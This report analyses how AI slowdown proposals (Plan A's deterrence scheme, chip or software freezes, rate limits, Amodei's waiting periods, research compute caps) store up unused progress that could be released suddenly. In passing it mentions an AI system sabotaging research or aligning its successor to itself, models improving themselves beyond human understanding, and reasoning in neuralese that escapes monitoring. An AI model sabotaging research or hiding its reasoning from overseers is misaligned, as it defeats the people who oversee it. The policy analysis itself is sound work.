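A simplified version of the group's forecasting model shows where a factor of five could come from. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. A developer with ten times the compute can run more experiments. It also reaches any given level of capability with cruder algorithms, so it has more easy improvements left to find. At that level, the two effects together speed up progress by

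10^[(λ + β)/(1 + β)].

If λ is 0.4 and β is 1, the result is 10^0.7, or about five. This value of λ matches the 2.5-fold slowdown that the model gives for a tenfold cut in experiments, and the value of β is illustrative.

The true factor could be quite different. In simulations with a modified version of the full model, a tenfold cut in a company's research compute made progress about 6x slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x. The table assumes that every tenfold increase speeds up progress by as much as a tenfold cut slows it, and that the explosion would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

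| Speedup for each 10x of compute | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 12x faster, 30 days | 150x faster, 2.4 days |
| 5x | 25x faster, 15 days | 625x faster, 14 hours |
| 8x | 64x faster, 6 days | 4,100x faster, 2 hours |

The last column is hard to believe, and a commenter on Davidson's post explained why. Some steps take time however many chips a developer has. A week-long experiment, for example, gives no usable result until the week is over. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to get around almost every such delay at once, with no time to check that their shortcuts worked.

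If 10% of the year is waiting that more chips can't shorten, the explosion takes at least 36 days. A breakdown in 2033 would shorten it to about 50 days and one in 2040 to about 37, so the second hundredfold increase in chips would add little speed. The objection is a good reason to doubt the 600x figure, but an explosion that took 50 days instead of a year would still leave governments very little time to react.

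The later chips would also let more projects set off an explosion. As more companies and countries acquired enough compute during the 2030s, each would have more rivals to fear. Davidson thinks this could tempt a government to break the deal first so that nobody else could. Banned algorithms add to the danger because a company that left the deal could start using all of them almost immediately.

How much the buildup matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and was 99% likely to kill everyone, Davidson reasons, making it faster could not make things much worse. But without the deal, a shortage of chips might have prevented an explosion, in which case the buildup could cause one. By the bottleneck formula described earlier, 100 times as many chips would raise the maximum speed of research 100-fold.

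### How likely is a breakdown?

Alexander thinks a breakdown is the biggest risk of going too slowly. The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, cites another's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 7% a year, with a 19% chance of a breakdown in the first three years and a 31% chance in the next seven. Most breakdowns would therefore come after the stock of chips had already grown 100-fold.

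*Five counterintuitive insights* accepts that a badly run slowdown could be worse than none, partly because of the extra chips it might leave behind. The paper still favors a simple slowdown over none, and estimates a 50% chance of a great future with ten years of harsh, uniform compute caps, compared with 20% with no slowdown. Its estimate for Plan A is 95%, but that assumes the world follows the scenario, in which the deal doesn't break down.

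### Would anyone destroy the data centers?

Plan A guards against a breakdown with mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country can easily attack the other's. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either side cheats, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the cheater's data centers.

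Under the plan, ideally nobody would need to drop a bomb. Because the Americans could not defend a site in Mongolia, they would destroy it themselves as they left, to stop China from seizing it. Each country would keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage" at home, roughly matching what it had before the deal. If the plan worked, it would remove nearly all of the hardware overhang, but it could not remove the algorithmic overhang, because developers would already have read the published algorithms.

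Davidson worries that inspectors might take several days to notice a violation, and by then an intelligence explosion could be well under way or finished. He also worries that a cheating country could copy its models and algorithms to another site before anyone struck.

He also doubts that the other country could destroy the chips quickly enough. The cheater might have disabled the shutdown mechanism and prepared troops to defend the site. Having more countries involved would make this harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of China but not of the United States, so Americans would have to trust China to destroy them.

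Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destruction would also worsen China's position, because in the scenario it has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040 but only a tenth as much in cold storage. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from rebuilding, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

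The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also discouraging. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking first. In Plan A, the same fear would deter a country from destroying a cheater's data centers, even though the plan depends on its willingness to do so. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That might make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

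False alarms are a serious concern, because an intelligence explosion is much harder to detect than a missile launch. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, compares the situation to a nuclear standoff with no radar, in which a panel of quarrelsome experts has to decide whether anyone has launched. A country might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its economy depends less on AI chips than its rival's. The plan has no set procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. One of its authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation and invited 1a3orn to propose a better one, but did not explain how either side would know when to act.

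Finding somewhere to put the data centers could also be difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who couldn't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers if they were told that Canada had been picked as "a soft target for the US". Mowshowitz did not think this would be especially hard if the economics worked.

### Freezing chips instead of software

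Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Much less unused progress would build up, so a breakdown would be less dangerous.

Plan A increases the number of chips on purpose, largely because of secret projects. Governments can watch and defend a data center, but a published algorithm soon reaches everyone. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of all AI progress under Plan A's open research, if half of that progress came from chips and half from algorithms and data. This assumes that about 67% of the progress in algorithms and data leaks, but only about 10% of the finished models. If all progress came from algorithms and data, the share would be 67%.

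Extra chips can also help make AI safer. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers, called "neuralese", might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. With more chips, governments could ban neuralese and still get equally capable models. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage, though he thinks researchers will have to learn to make neuralese models safe eventually.

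The AI Futures Project has partly conceded his point. Its *Additional research for Plan A* says that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would address the tinder problem and be easier to enforce. In the discussion below it, the group repeated that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. A commenter on the group's announcement, who had worked on the scenario for months, guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply alone would often gain 15 to 30 years.

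However, capability would still rise under a freeze on chips. In the 2027 simulation described earlier, algorithms still improved at about half their normal rate without new chips, or roughly 2.4x a year. Over ten years that would multiply effective compute about 7,800 times, close to the 10,000-fold growth in chips under Plan A. Governments would still have to limit software if they wanted a slow rise. But if the deal then failed, nobody would have 10,000 times as many chips to run AI researchers on, and new chip factories would take years to build.

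The choice is therefore partly between two ways for a ceiling to break. Letting the chip supply grow makes an open breakdown worse, while letting software improve makes evasion easier. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk of breakdown at 50%, and the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal or forces its members to act at about 20%. It rates the outcome of a breakdown as slightly better, by a factor of about 1.3, but still treats breakdown as the larger risk overall. These estimates seem to favor Davidson's alternative, though the 20% is for Plan A, which holds algorithms back, and would be higher if software kept improving.

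Davidson would start with software because it keeps more options open. If software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy valuable existing data centers. This is a good argument for not building the chips too early, but a weaker one for improving the software, because a published algorithm can't be taken back either. Davidson suggests reducing leaks by improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at large scale.

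Readers of Forethought's post raised two other problems. Software progress is less predictable, because someone might discover a new kind of AI that learns from far less data. It is also harder to govern, because two presidents would have to agree on which research is dangerous, whereas chips are relatively easy to count.

### Stopping both

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would restrict both inputs. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

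The research ban is essential because, if algorithms kept improving 6x a year, developers under the cap could match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP training runs in about two and a half years. If the ban worked, the algorithmic overhang would grow very little, although useful ideas might still come from mathematics, neuroscience or small experiments that inspectors missed.

Chips could still accumulate if factories kept making them for permitted uses. If spending stayed flat and chips became 30% more cost-effective every year, the world's stock of computing power would grow about 38-fold in ten years, assuming none wore out. Even if the coalition stopped all production of AI chips, manufacturers would learn to make better chips for phones and other devices, and some of that knowledge would apply to AI chips. Developers would also remember how to train today's models, so they could return to training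 runs of 10²⁶ operations soon after the ceiling broke.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject the claim that racing ahead would avoid the danger. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might quickly discover far more efficient algorithms and chips. Together with the older worry that many copies of an AI could run on the hardware used to train it, this means a sudden jump could happen even without a ceiling.

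According to Mowshowitz, Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. But Soares thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely. Plan A describes a full stop as a serious option but predicts that it would be unstable, since countries would give up the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasted. One commenter disagreed, reasoning that a simple rule against training new models would be easier to keep than a long series of judgments about which models are safe.

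Nobody has shown which kind of deal would last longer. If both lasted ten years and then broke down, MIRI's deal would leave up to about 38 times the starting computing power, assuming flat spending. Plan A would leave 10,000 times the starting amount, unless someone carried out the threat to destroy it.

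## Does a rate limit avoid the overhang or only defer it?

A rate limit, which lets AI keep improving but only so much at a time, stores roughly the same overhang as a ceiling that causes the same delay. It stores less unused progress than a ceiling of the same length, but only because it delays AI less. This matters because many people who want AI development to slow down but not stop favor a rate limit, and they expect it to avoid the jump that might follow a ceiling.

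### The case for pacing over pausing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes a pause but wants governments to prepare for pacing. His essay *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026) argued that there is little compute overhang today because researchers have made each breakthrough about as early as the hardware allowed. The next step usually has to wait for more hardware, which gives people time to deal with problems. He thought a pause would put this favorable situation at risk.

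By November, Leicht (2026) was describing pacing as "flattening the curve" of AI progress in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Governments would let companies go faster when security and society's defenses were keeping up, and slow them down otherwise. He worries more about speed itself than about any one danger, because passing a law can take longer than building the next model, and a lot could go wrong between two quarterly safety reports. He thinks even people who want fast progress might support pacing, because AI that advances faster than the government can keep up with could provoke a crackdown close to nationalization.

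Some supporters want only a mild slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up, but expected that progress would "still seem fast". Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

In this view, under a rate limit, companies use progress as it arrives and people adapt to each level of capability before the next, so years of progress don't come out at once. For similar reasons, AI Impacts suggested raising a ceiling gradually instead of simply ending it. Smoother progress would help governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare.

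Economic theory also provides some support. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology that might turn out to be harmful, and the company cannot scale it back down. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The company takes more risk than society would like and may know things the regulator does not. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and adjusts future maximums as it learns more.

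Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit guarantees society the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company knows. If a risk-seeking company chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution too. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

However, the proof does not favor steady progress over a pause, because a pause is one kind of adaptive speed limit in which the regulator sets the permitted increase at zero for as long as it likes. The model also does not include chips or algorithms that build up while the company waits, so it cannot show whether a speed limit avoids an overhang.

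### How fast the gap grows

None of these writers calculates how much unused progress a rate limit would store. The formula below is an original extension of the one for a ceiling. Suppose that the effective compute developers could use grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, and the law lets them use only *r* of that growth. Starting with no overhang, after *T* years,

overhang = (*g* − *r*) × *T*.

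A ceiling is a rate limit with *r* equal to zero. If *r* is at least *g*, the limit has no effect, so no overhang builds up.

At the earlier rate of 18x a year, *g* is about 1.26. Half that speed is about 4.2x a year, which compounds to 18x over two years. A rate limit set at half speed therefore builds up an overhang of 18x after two years and 324x after four, while a ceiling builds up 324x in two.

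| Growth the limit allows | Overhang after 2 years | Overhang after 4 years | Delay after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ceiling) | 324x | 105,000x | 4 years |
| 2x a year | 81x | 6,600x | 3 years |
| 4.2x a year (half speed) | 18x | 324x | 2 years |
| 9x a year | 4x | 16x | 1 year |

A limit on training compute alone would build up a much smaller overhang. Suppose developers may double their largest training run once a year while their chips triple. The gap then grows 1.5x a year and reaches about 5x after four years. But developers can still use better algorithms, so AI would be only about seven months behind the unrestricted path.

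Felipe Calero described the same process without numbers in his essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* The longer a slowdown lasts, the further the best possible system moves ahead of the best legal one. Unlike a pause, a slowdown lets capability rise, which releases some of the overhang. Calero thinks the remaining overhang matters even if nobody plans to release it, because it makes the limit easier and more tempting to break.

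### The same delay stores the same overhang

The last two columns of the table are closely related, which none of the sources points out. After *T* years under a rate limit, AI reaches a level that it would have reached after (*r*/*g*) × *T* years without one. The delay is the difference between the two:

delay = *T* − (*r*/*g*) × *T* = (*g* − *r*) × *T*/*g*.

Multiplying the delay by *g* gives the overhang, so

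overhang = *g* × delay.

If chips and algorithms improve at the same rate with or without a limit, any limit that delays AI also builds up an overhang. Two years of delay leave two years of unused progress, whether the delay comes from a two-year ceiling or from four years at half speed.

One possible exception is a limit that doesn't slow overall progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, progress might be as fast as it would be without a limit, with neither a delay nor an overhang. But a half-speed limit delays progress by six months every year, so only a mild limit could plausibly prevent enough setbacks to make up for the delay it causes.

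Whether a rate limit avoids a single release day also depends on how the limit ends. If a government abolished a half-speed limit after four years, developers could make the same 324x jump as after a two-year ceiling. Having trained a series of steadily stronger models in the meantime might help, but it would not make the jump smaller.

The jump would also start from a higher level. When a two-year ceiling ends, effective compute can jump from its starting level to 324 times that level. After four years at half speed, it has already reached 324 times the starting level and can jump to 105,000 times. People would have had more practice with strong systems by then, but the later jump could still be worse if danger rises with capability.

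The government could instead raise the limit to 76x a year, one and a half times ordinary speed on a logarithmic scale, which would eliminate the overhang in four years. It could also raise a ceiling gradually in the same way. Or it could hold growth at 18x a year indefinitely, which would keep AI two years behind and the overhang at 324x. A smooth release depends on the government taking one of these options, and a rate limit does not guarantee that it will.

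### What people gain from a slower climb

A rate limit can still be better than a ceiling that causes the same delay, because it changes which systems people have time to study. Calero uses the idea of a critical window, a range of capability in which preparation is most useful but AI is not yet very dangerous. Researchers studying misalignment, for example, could run realistic experiments in this window and get a lot of help from AI.

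A six-month pause before the window would make AI reach it later but would not lengthen the time spent inside it. AI would still pass through at the usual speed, or faster if any overhang remained. Calero therefore wants a slowdown that lasts through the window.

The next table, also calculated for this report, compares three ways to reach 324 times today's effective compute by the end of the fourth year. All three leave AI two years behind the unrestricted path, with a further 324x increase available but unused.

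| Schedule | Time between today's level and 18x | Time between 18x and 324x |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for two years, then ordinary speed | 3 years | 1 year |
| Half speed for four years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Ordinary speed for two years, then stop for two | 1 year | 3 years |

If the most useful time is near the top of the range, as AI Impacts suspects, the late pause is best. But the government would have to know where the top is, and development would continue at full speed until the pause. Half speed is safer for a government that does not know where the window begins. Calero thinks the best policy might combine the two by slowing development as it approaches a window, pausing it there, and resuming slowly once more preparation at that level would bring little benefit.

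All of this assumes that people will notice danger in time. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. A lower speed gives the driver more time to react, but that helps only if the driver sees the edge before reaching it. Calero accepts that a pause could be right if harm appears abruptly or if no good warning signs exist.

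### Would a rate limit last longer?

A rate limit that halves the speed of progress has to last twice as long as a ceiling to cause the same delay. At the roughly 7% yearly risk of breakdown estimated for an international slowdown, a two-year ceiling has a 13% chance of breaking early, and a four-year rate limit has a 24% chance. The rate limit would need about half the yearly risk to have the same chance of breaking early as the ceiling.

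A rate limit might avoid the overhang. Companies would still have better models to sell, and officials would not have to choose one day on which to permit a jump. Koh and Sanguanmoo's time-consistency result also suggests that a regulator could stick with a rate limit, though their model leaves out the growing temptation to break it. A rival's progress might also be less of a threat. Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal.

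A rate limit could cause constant arguments about how to measure the speed of progress. It needs a new threshold every few months, whereas a ceiling needs only one, and developers will have a reason to dispute each new threshold. One supporter quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* admitted having no idea how to measure the limit.

Revenue would probably make a rate limit more popular and its overhang larger. Over four years at half speed, AI would gain about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the past, the leading company's revenue grew about 16-fold with a gain of that size. Some of the money would pay for chips and research, so *g* would stay high. In the earlier example of a narrow cap, weaker revenue and investment cut the two-year overhang from 324x to 156x. So for the same delay, a rate limit would probably build up a somewhat larger overhang than a narrow cap.

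In the discussion under *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a point-by-point reply to his March essay, Leicht predicted that a pause would badly hurt developers whose business depends on rapid expansion. He does not see the fall in investment as an advantage, however. He argued that companies and governments would still know advanced AI was possible and would look for other ways to build it, perhaps some designed to escape notice. A ceiling might therefore leave fewer spare chips but make the next breakthrough harder to predict.

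### When AI speeds up research

The calculations so far keep *g* constant, but a rate limit lets AI research tools improve, which could raise *g*. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that an 18-point gain on the index would make researchers 4.7 times as productive, though they thought this estimate was very likely too high.

Suppose that the growth rate *g* doubles after two years of a half-speed limit and the limit stays the same. The gap then grows 76x a year instead of 4.2x, so four years after the limit began, the overhang is about 105,000x instead of 324x. In orders of magnitude, the gap grows three times as fast as before, because the limit allows half of the original growth but none of the increase.

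Even a mild limit can build up an overhang if research speeds up. A limit set at today's 18x a year would store nothing at first. If AI then doubled the speed of research, the limit would store 18x a year, as much as a complete ceiling would store today. Ball's temporary limit would be looser, but it too would start to store progress once research moved faster than the limit allowed. Leicht wants the ability to slow down even if AI only assists researchers and no intelligence explosion follows. A limit would do the most good during such an acceleration, which is also when its overhang would grow fastest.

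*contra leicht on ai pauses* dismisses compute overhang as unimportant because taking humans out of AI research would speed up progress much more. The size comparison is reasonable, but the two effects are hard to separate. If a limit held back new models while AI systems kept inventing better algorithms, those algorithms would add to the overhang.

A government could avoid much of this by limiting research as well. Calero proposes a cap on each company's total compute for research and development, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would stop companies from putting their whole allowance into one model. He calls restrictions on research compute the closest thing to a real speed brake. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap that works similarly, and estimates that it would delay an intelligence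 explosion by a year.

Restricting research could greatly reduce the overhang. Suppose a half-speed limit is in force, and restrictions on research slow algorithmic progress from 6x to 2x a year while chips keep tripling. The effective compute available to developers would then grow 6x a year, while the limit would allow 4.2x. After four years the overhang would be 4x instead of 324x, although AI would still be two years behind the unrestricted path. The equal-delay rule no longer applies, because most of the delay comes from research that nobody has done.

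Enforcement would be harder than for training runs, because research consists of many small experiments and a company might label some of them as work for customers. Calero also points out that published research and ideas that spread between companies could keep algorithms improving across the field even if every company obeyed its cap.

### How the gap could close without a jump

A rate limit can also get rid of an overhang without releasing it suddenly. If *g* falls below *r*, permitted capability rises faster than achievable capability, and the gap shrinks. Calero suggests that AI progress might eventually slow by itself because growth in computing power could run into physical limits, new algorithms could become harder to find, and existing ones could approach the best efficiency that theory allows. A government could keep a slowly rising cap in place until developers had no practical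 way to exceed it.

The gap does not close on the day *g* falls below *r*, though. If the new, slower growth rate is *g*₂, closing it takes

(*g* − *r*) × *T*/(*r* − *g*₂)

more years. After four years at half speed, with 324x stored, the limit would have to stay in place for:

- four more years if progress in chips and algorithms stopped completely
- almost eight years if it slowed to 2x a year
- almost 17 years if it slowed to 3x a year

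A rate limit has an advantage over a fixed ceiling because it can eventually let legal capability catch up with what is possible. Under a fixed ceiling, even if all progress in chips and algorithms stopped, the overhang would stay the same size unless old chips wore out or people forgot how to use the methods. But the rate limit would have to last almost 12 years in total in the 2x case, and with a 7% risk of breaking each year, it has about a 56% chance of breaking before then.

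A long slowdown could help lower *g* by reducing demand for chips, because manufacturers improve chips partly by making more of them. Calero expects this effect from five years of limits on research compute but not from a six-month pause, though he is not confident. A looser limit that kept revenue growing would weaken the effect.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period sets the length of the delay instead of the speed of progress. Suppose companies must hold every finished model for three months before using it, and research continues at its normal speed. At 18x a year, the overhang between the models in use and the newest ones stays at about 2.1x however long the rule lasts, as the equal-delay formula implies. If *g* doubled, the overhang would rise to about 4.2x and stay there.

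*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a much shorter wait of 14 days before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A wait that keeps growing becomes a rate limit. If it grew by six months every year, models in use would improve at half speed, and the overhang would be 324x after four years.

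If the waiting period also slows research, developers would recover less of the lost time when the rule ended, because they would still have to do the missing research. When each model helps to build the next, delaying one may also delay the one after it, and these delays can add up.

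## Do the speed limits proposed in 2026 slow AI research or only hold back its results?

The proposals do both, but in very different proportions. A cap on research compute mostly slows research, a delay to a training run mostly holds back results, and a waiting period falls somewhere between the two.

Whether a rule slows research or only holds back its results determines how much progress is released when the rule ends. Researchers can immediately use an algorithm they had already found, but they still have to do any research that the rule prevented.

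Some people who propose limits have made this point. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warned that delaying training runs without slowing software progress creates a "software overhang". Progress could come in sudden bursts once regulators approved the runs, and China could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, counts a company as pausing whether it stops only its largest training runs or stops small-scale capability research too. A company that stopped only the largest runs would keep collecting improvements for its next large run.

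None of the proposals below stops American companies from buying chips, so hardware overhang can build up under all of them.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that companies should have to wait before using a much more capable frontier model to improve later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic is experimenting with its own 14-day wait, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

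During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new one would make research twice as fast. In 60 days with the old model, they get through what would have taken 30 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days of progress. In general, if the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait costs about five days. If it speeds up research tenfold, the same wait costs 54 days. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI is doing most of the research, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

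Ending the rule does not recover the research lost while it was in force, but researchers can immediately use the newest model. If effective compute grows at the usual 18x a year, that model is ahead of the one they were allowed to use by about 1.1x under a 14-day wait, and by 1.6x to 2x under a wait of 60 to 90 days. The public would see no jump on the day the rule ended, because the wait does not stop a company from training or selling its newest model. Research would go faster from then on.

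In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how these delays add up from one model to the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stressed that the uncertainty is high, and he generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

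Häggström calculated that if Claude goes through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits would gain at most 84 days. Gaining the full 84 days requires research to stop completely during each wait, so that no overhang builds up. If researchers carry on at half the speed the new model would have allowed, the gain falls to 42 days.

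### How a company could work around the wait

A company would lose less if it saved suitable work for the waiting period. Researchers could run long experiments that need little help from AI, repair the software that manages their chips, or do safety tests they would have to do anyway. Two weeks of such work should be easy to find, but 90 days would be much harder to fill, which is a reason to expect a longer wait to slow research more per day.

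The words "significantly greater capabilities" in Amodei's proposal create another loophole. A company might improve its models in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimate does not account for this possibility.

Companies could also get research help from outside. Lifland points out that auditors would have to check that a company was not using competitors' public models for its own AI research, and that nobody was doing research with the public version of a restricted model and bringing the results back into the company. They would also have to account for all of the company's chips, since researchers could run the restricted model on hidden ones.

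### What Anthropic's six-week delay holds back

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. By contrast, Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks in the summer after two incidents, as Nolan (2026) reported.

This delay slows research much less, because researchers can keep improving the methods that the postponed run will use. Lifland estimated that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. If the estimate is about right, Anthropic will recover about 40 of the 42 days. The stored progress is small, about 1.4x in effective compute, but it is nearly all the progress that the delay held back.

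Amodei called the six-week pause very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be a substantial commercial sacrifice, since customers will get the model later. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend the time and computing power post-training them. If so, the pause might be close to Anthropic's normal schedule. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could probably check this, but the public cannot.

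Moving staff may slow research more. According to Parekh, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. A model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the effect:

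software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If the transfers removed a tenth of the labor that goes into capability research, progress would slow by about 6%. Over a year, that would delay research by about three weeks, much more than Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and AI could take over some of the missing work. Anthropic could move people back within days, but that would not recover the research they would have done in the meantime.

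Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. The pause holds results back from customers but does little to slow research. If the company trained several models before it resumed releases, the public could see a sudden jump in capability even if progress inside the company had been steady.

### Blocking models until they are safe enough

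Amodei's proposed law would go further than Anthropic's voluntary steps. He wants it to bar companies from crossing capability thresholds, in training or in deployment, until their safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

For a company that cannot meet the safety requirement, such a threshold works like a capability ceiling, and approval could lead to the kind of burst Lifland warned about. He prefers limits on research compute for now.

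The strongest argument for a threshold is that the block ends when the safeguards are ready, whereas a block with an expiry date may end before then. But safeguards that suit a model just over the threshold may not suit one built with a year of stored progress. Regulators could reduce this problem by approving a specific, limited increase in capability and requiring a new assessment before the next one.

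Lifland objects more to what seems to be Amodei's view that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

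In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of Amodei's legal proposals, including letting states pass stricter rules. But he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes a leading company can move its competitors toward better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks that influence isn't worth the acceleration, because Anthropic's race toward superintelligence gives other companies a reason to race too.

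Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In his September essay, he said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would gain much less time than that. Lifland estimates that even the 90-day version would gain only about five months, unless the agency lengthens the wait.

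### Doing research with nine-month-old models

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested making companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research. They expected this to lengthen the period of very fast progress. It would also delay the point when an AI system could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

Nine months of ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by about 8.7 and, at the recent pace, adds roughly 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point raises research productivity by 9%, which is probably too high. At that rate, the newest model would make researchers about three times as productive as they would be with the one they were allowed to use. Researchers would lose this help for as long as the rule lasted, and the research they didn't do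 as a result would not add to the overhang.

Abolishing the rule could then make research up to three times as productive within days. A government could avoid such a sudden jump by shortening the wait a month at a time.

A freeze would be more drastic than a lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes it as a ban on companies using any model above a set level of capability for AI research. The research assistant permitted under a nine-month lag keeps improving and stays nine months behind the best model, whereas under a freeze it never improves, so the gap widens every year. A freeze would prevent more research than a lag, and ending it suddenly would speed research up more.

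### Reserving chips for customers and safety

The August proposals would also reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the percentages if AI was improving too fast or too slowly.

The customer minimum is a large part of why the limits slow research. Without it, a company could free up chips for safety research by serving fewer customers and leave its capability research alone. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking the compute from customers does not change when any new capability arrives, while taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time.

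Gan's results also give a reason not to slow research at all. In his baseline case, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, an early burst of safety research using computing power diverted from customers cuts it to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cut capability research. Because the safety burst doesn't delay capability research, it creates no overhang. However, the result depends on how quickly extra computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured well.

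Companies would publish all code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so that auditors don't have to decide which safety projects also improve capabilities. A company would have less reason to hide capability research in the safety share, because its competitors would get the results too. But if a published method improves capabilities, every developer can store it for later, and the government cannot take it back.

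### A 15% cap on capability research

Larsen and Dean's proposal is the most direct attempt to slow research. Their cap covers all computing that improves capabilities at all, including experiments, preparing data, training better models and running AI assistants for this work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

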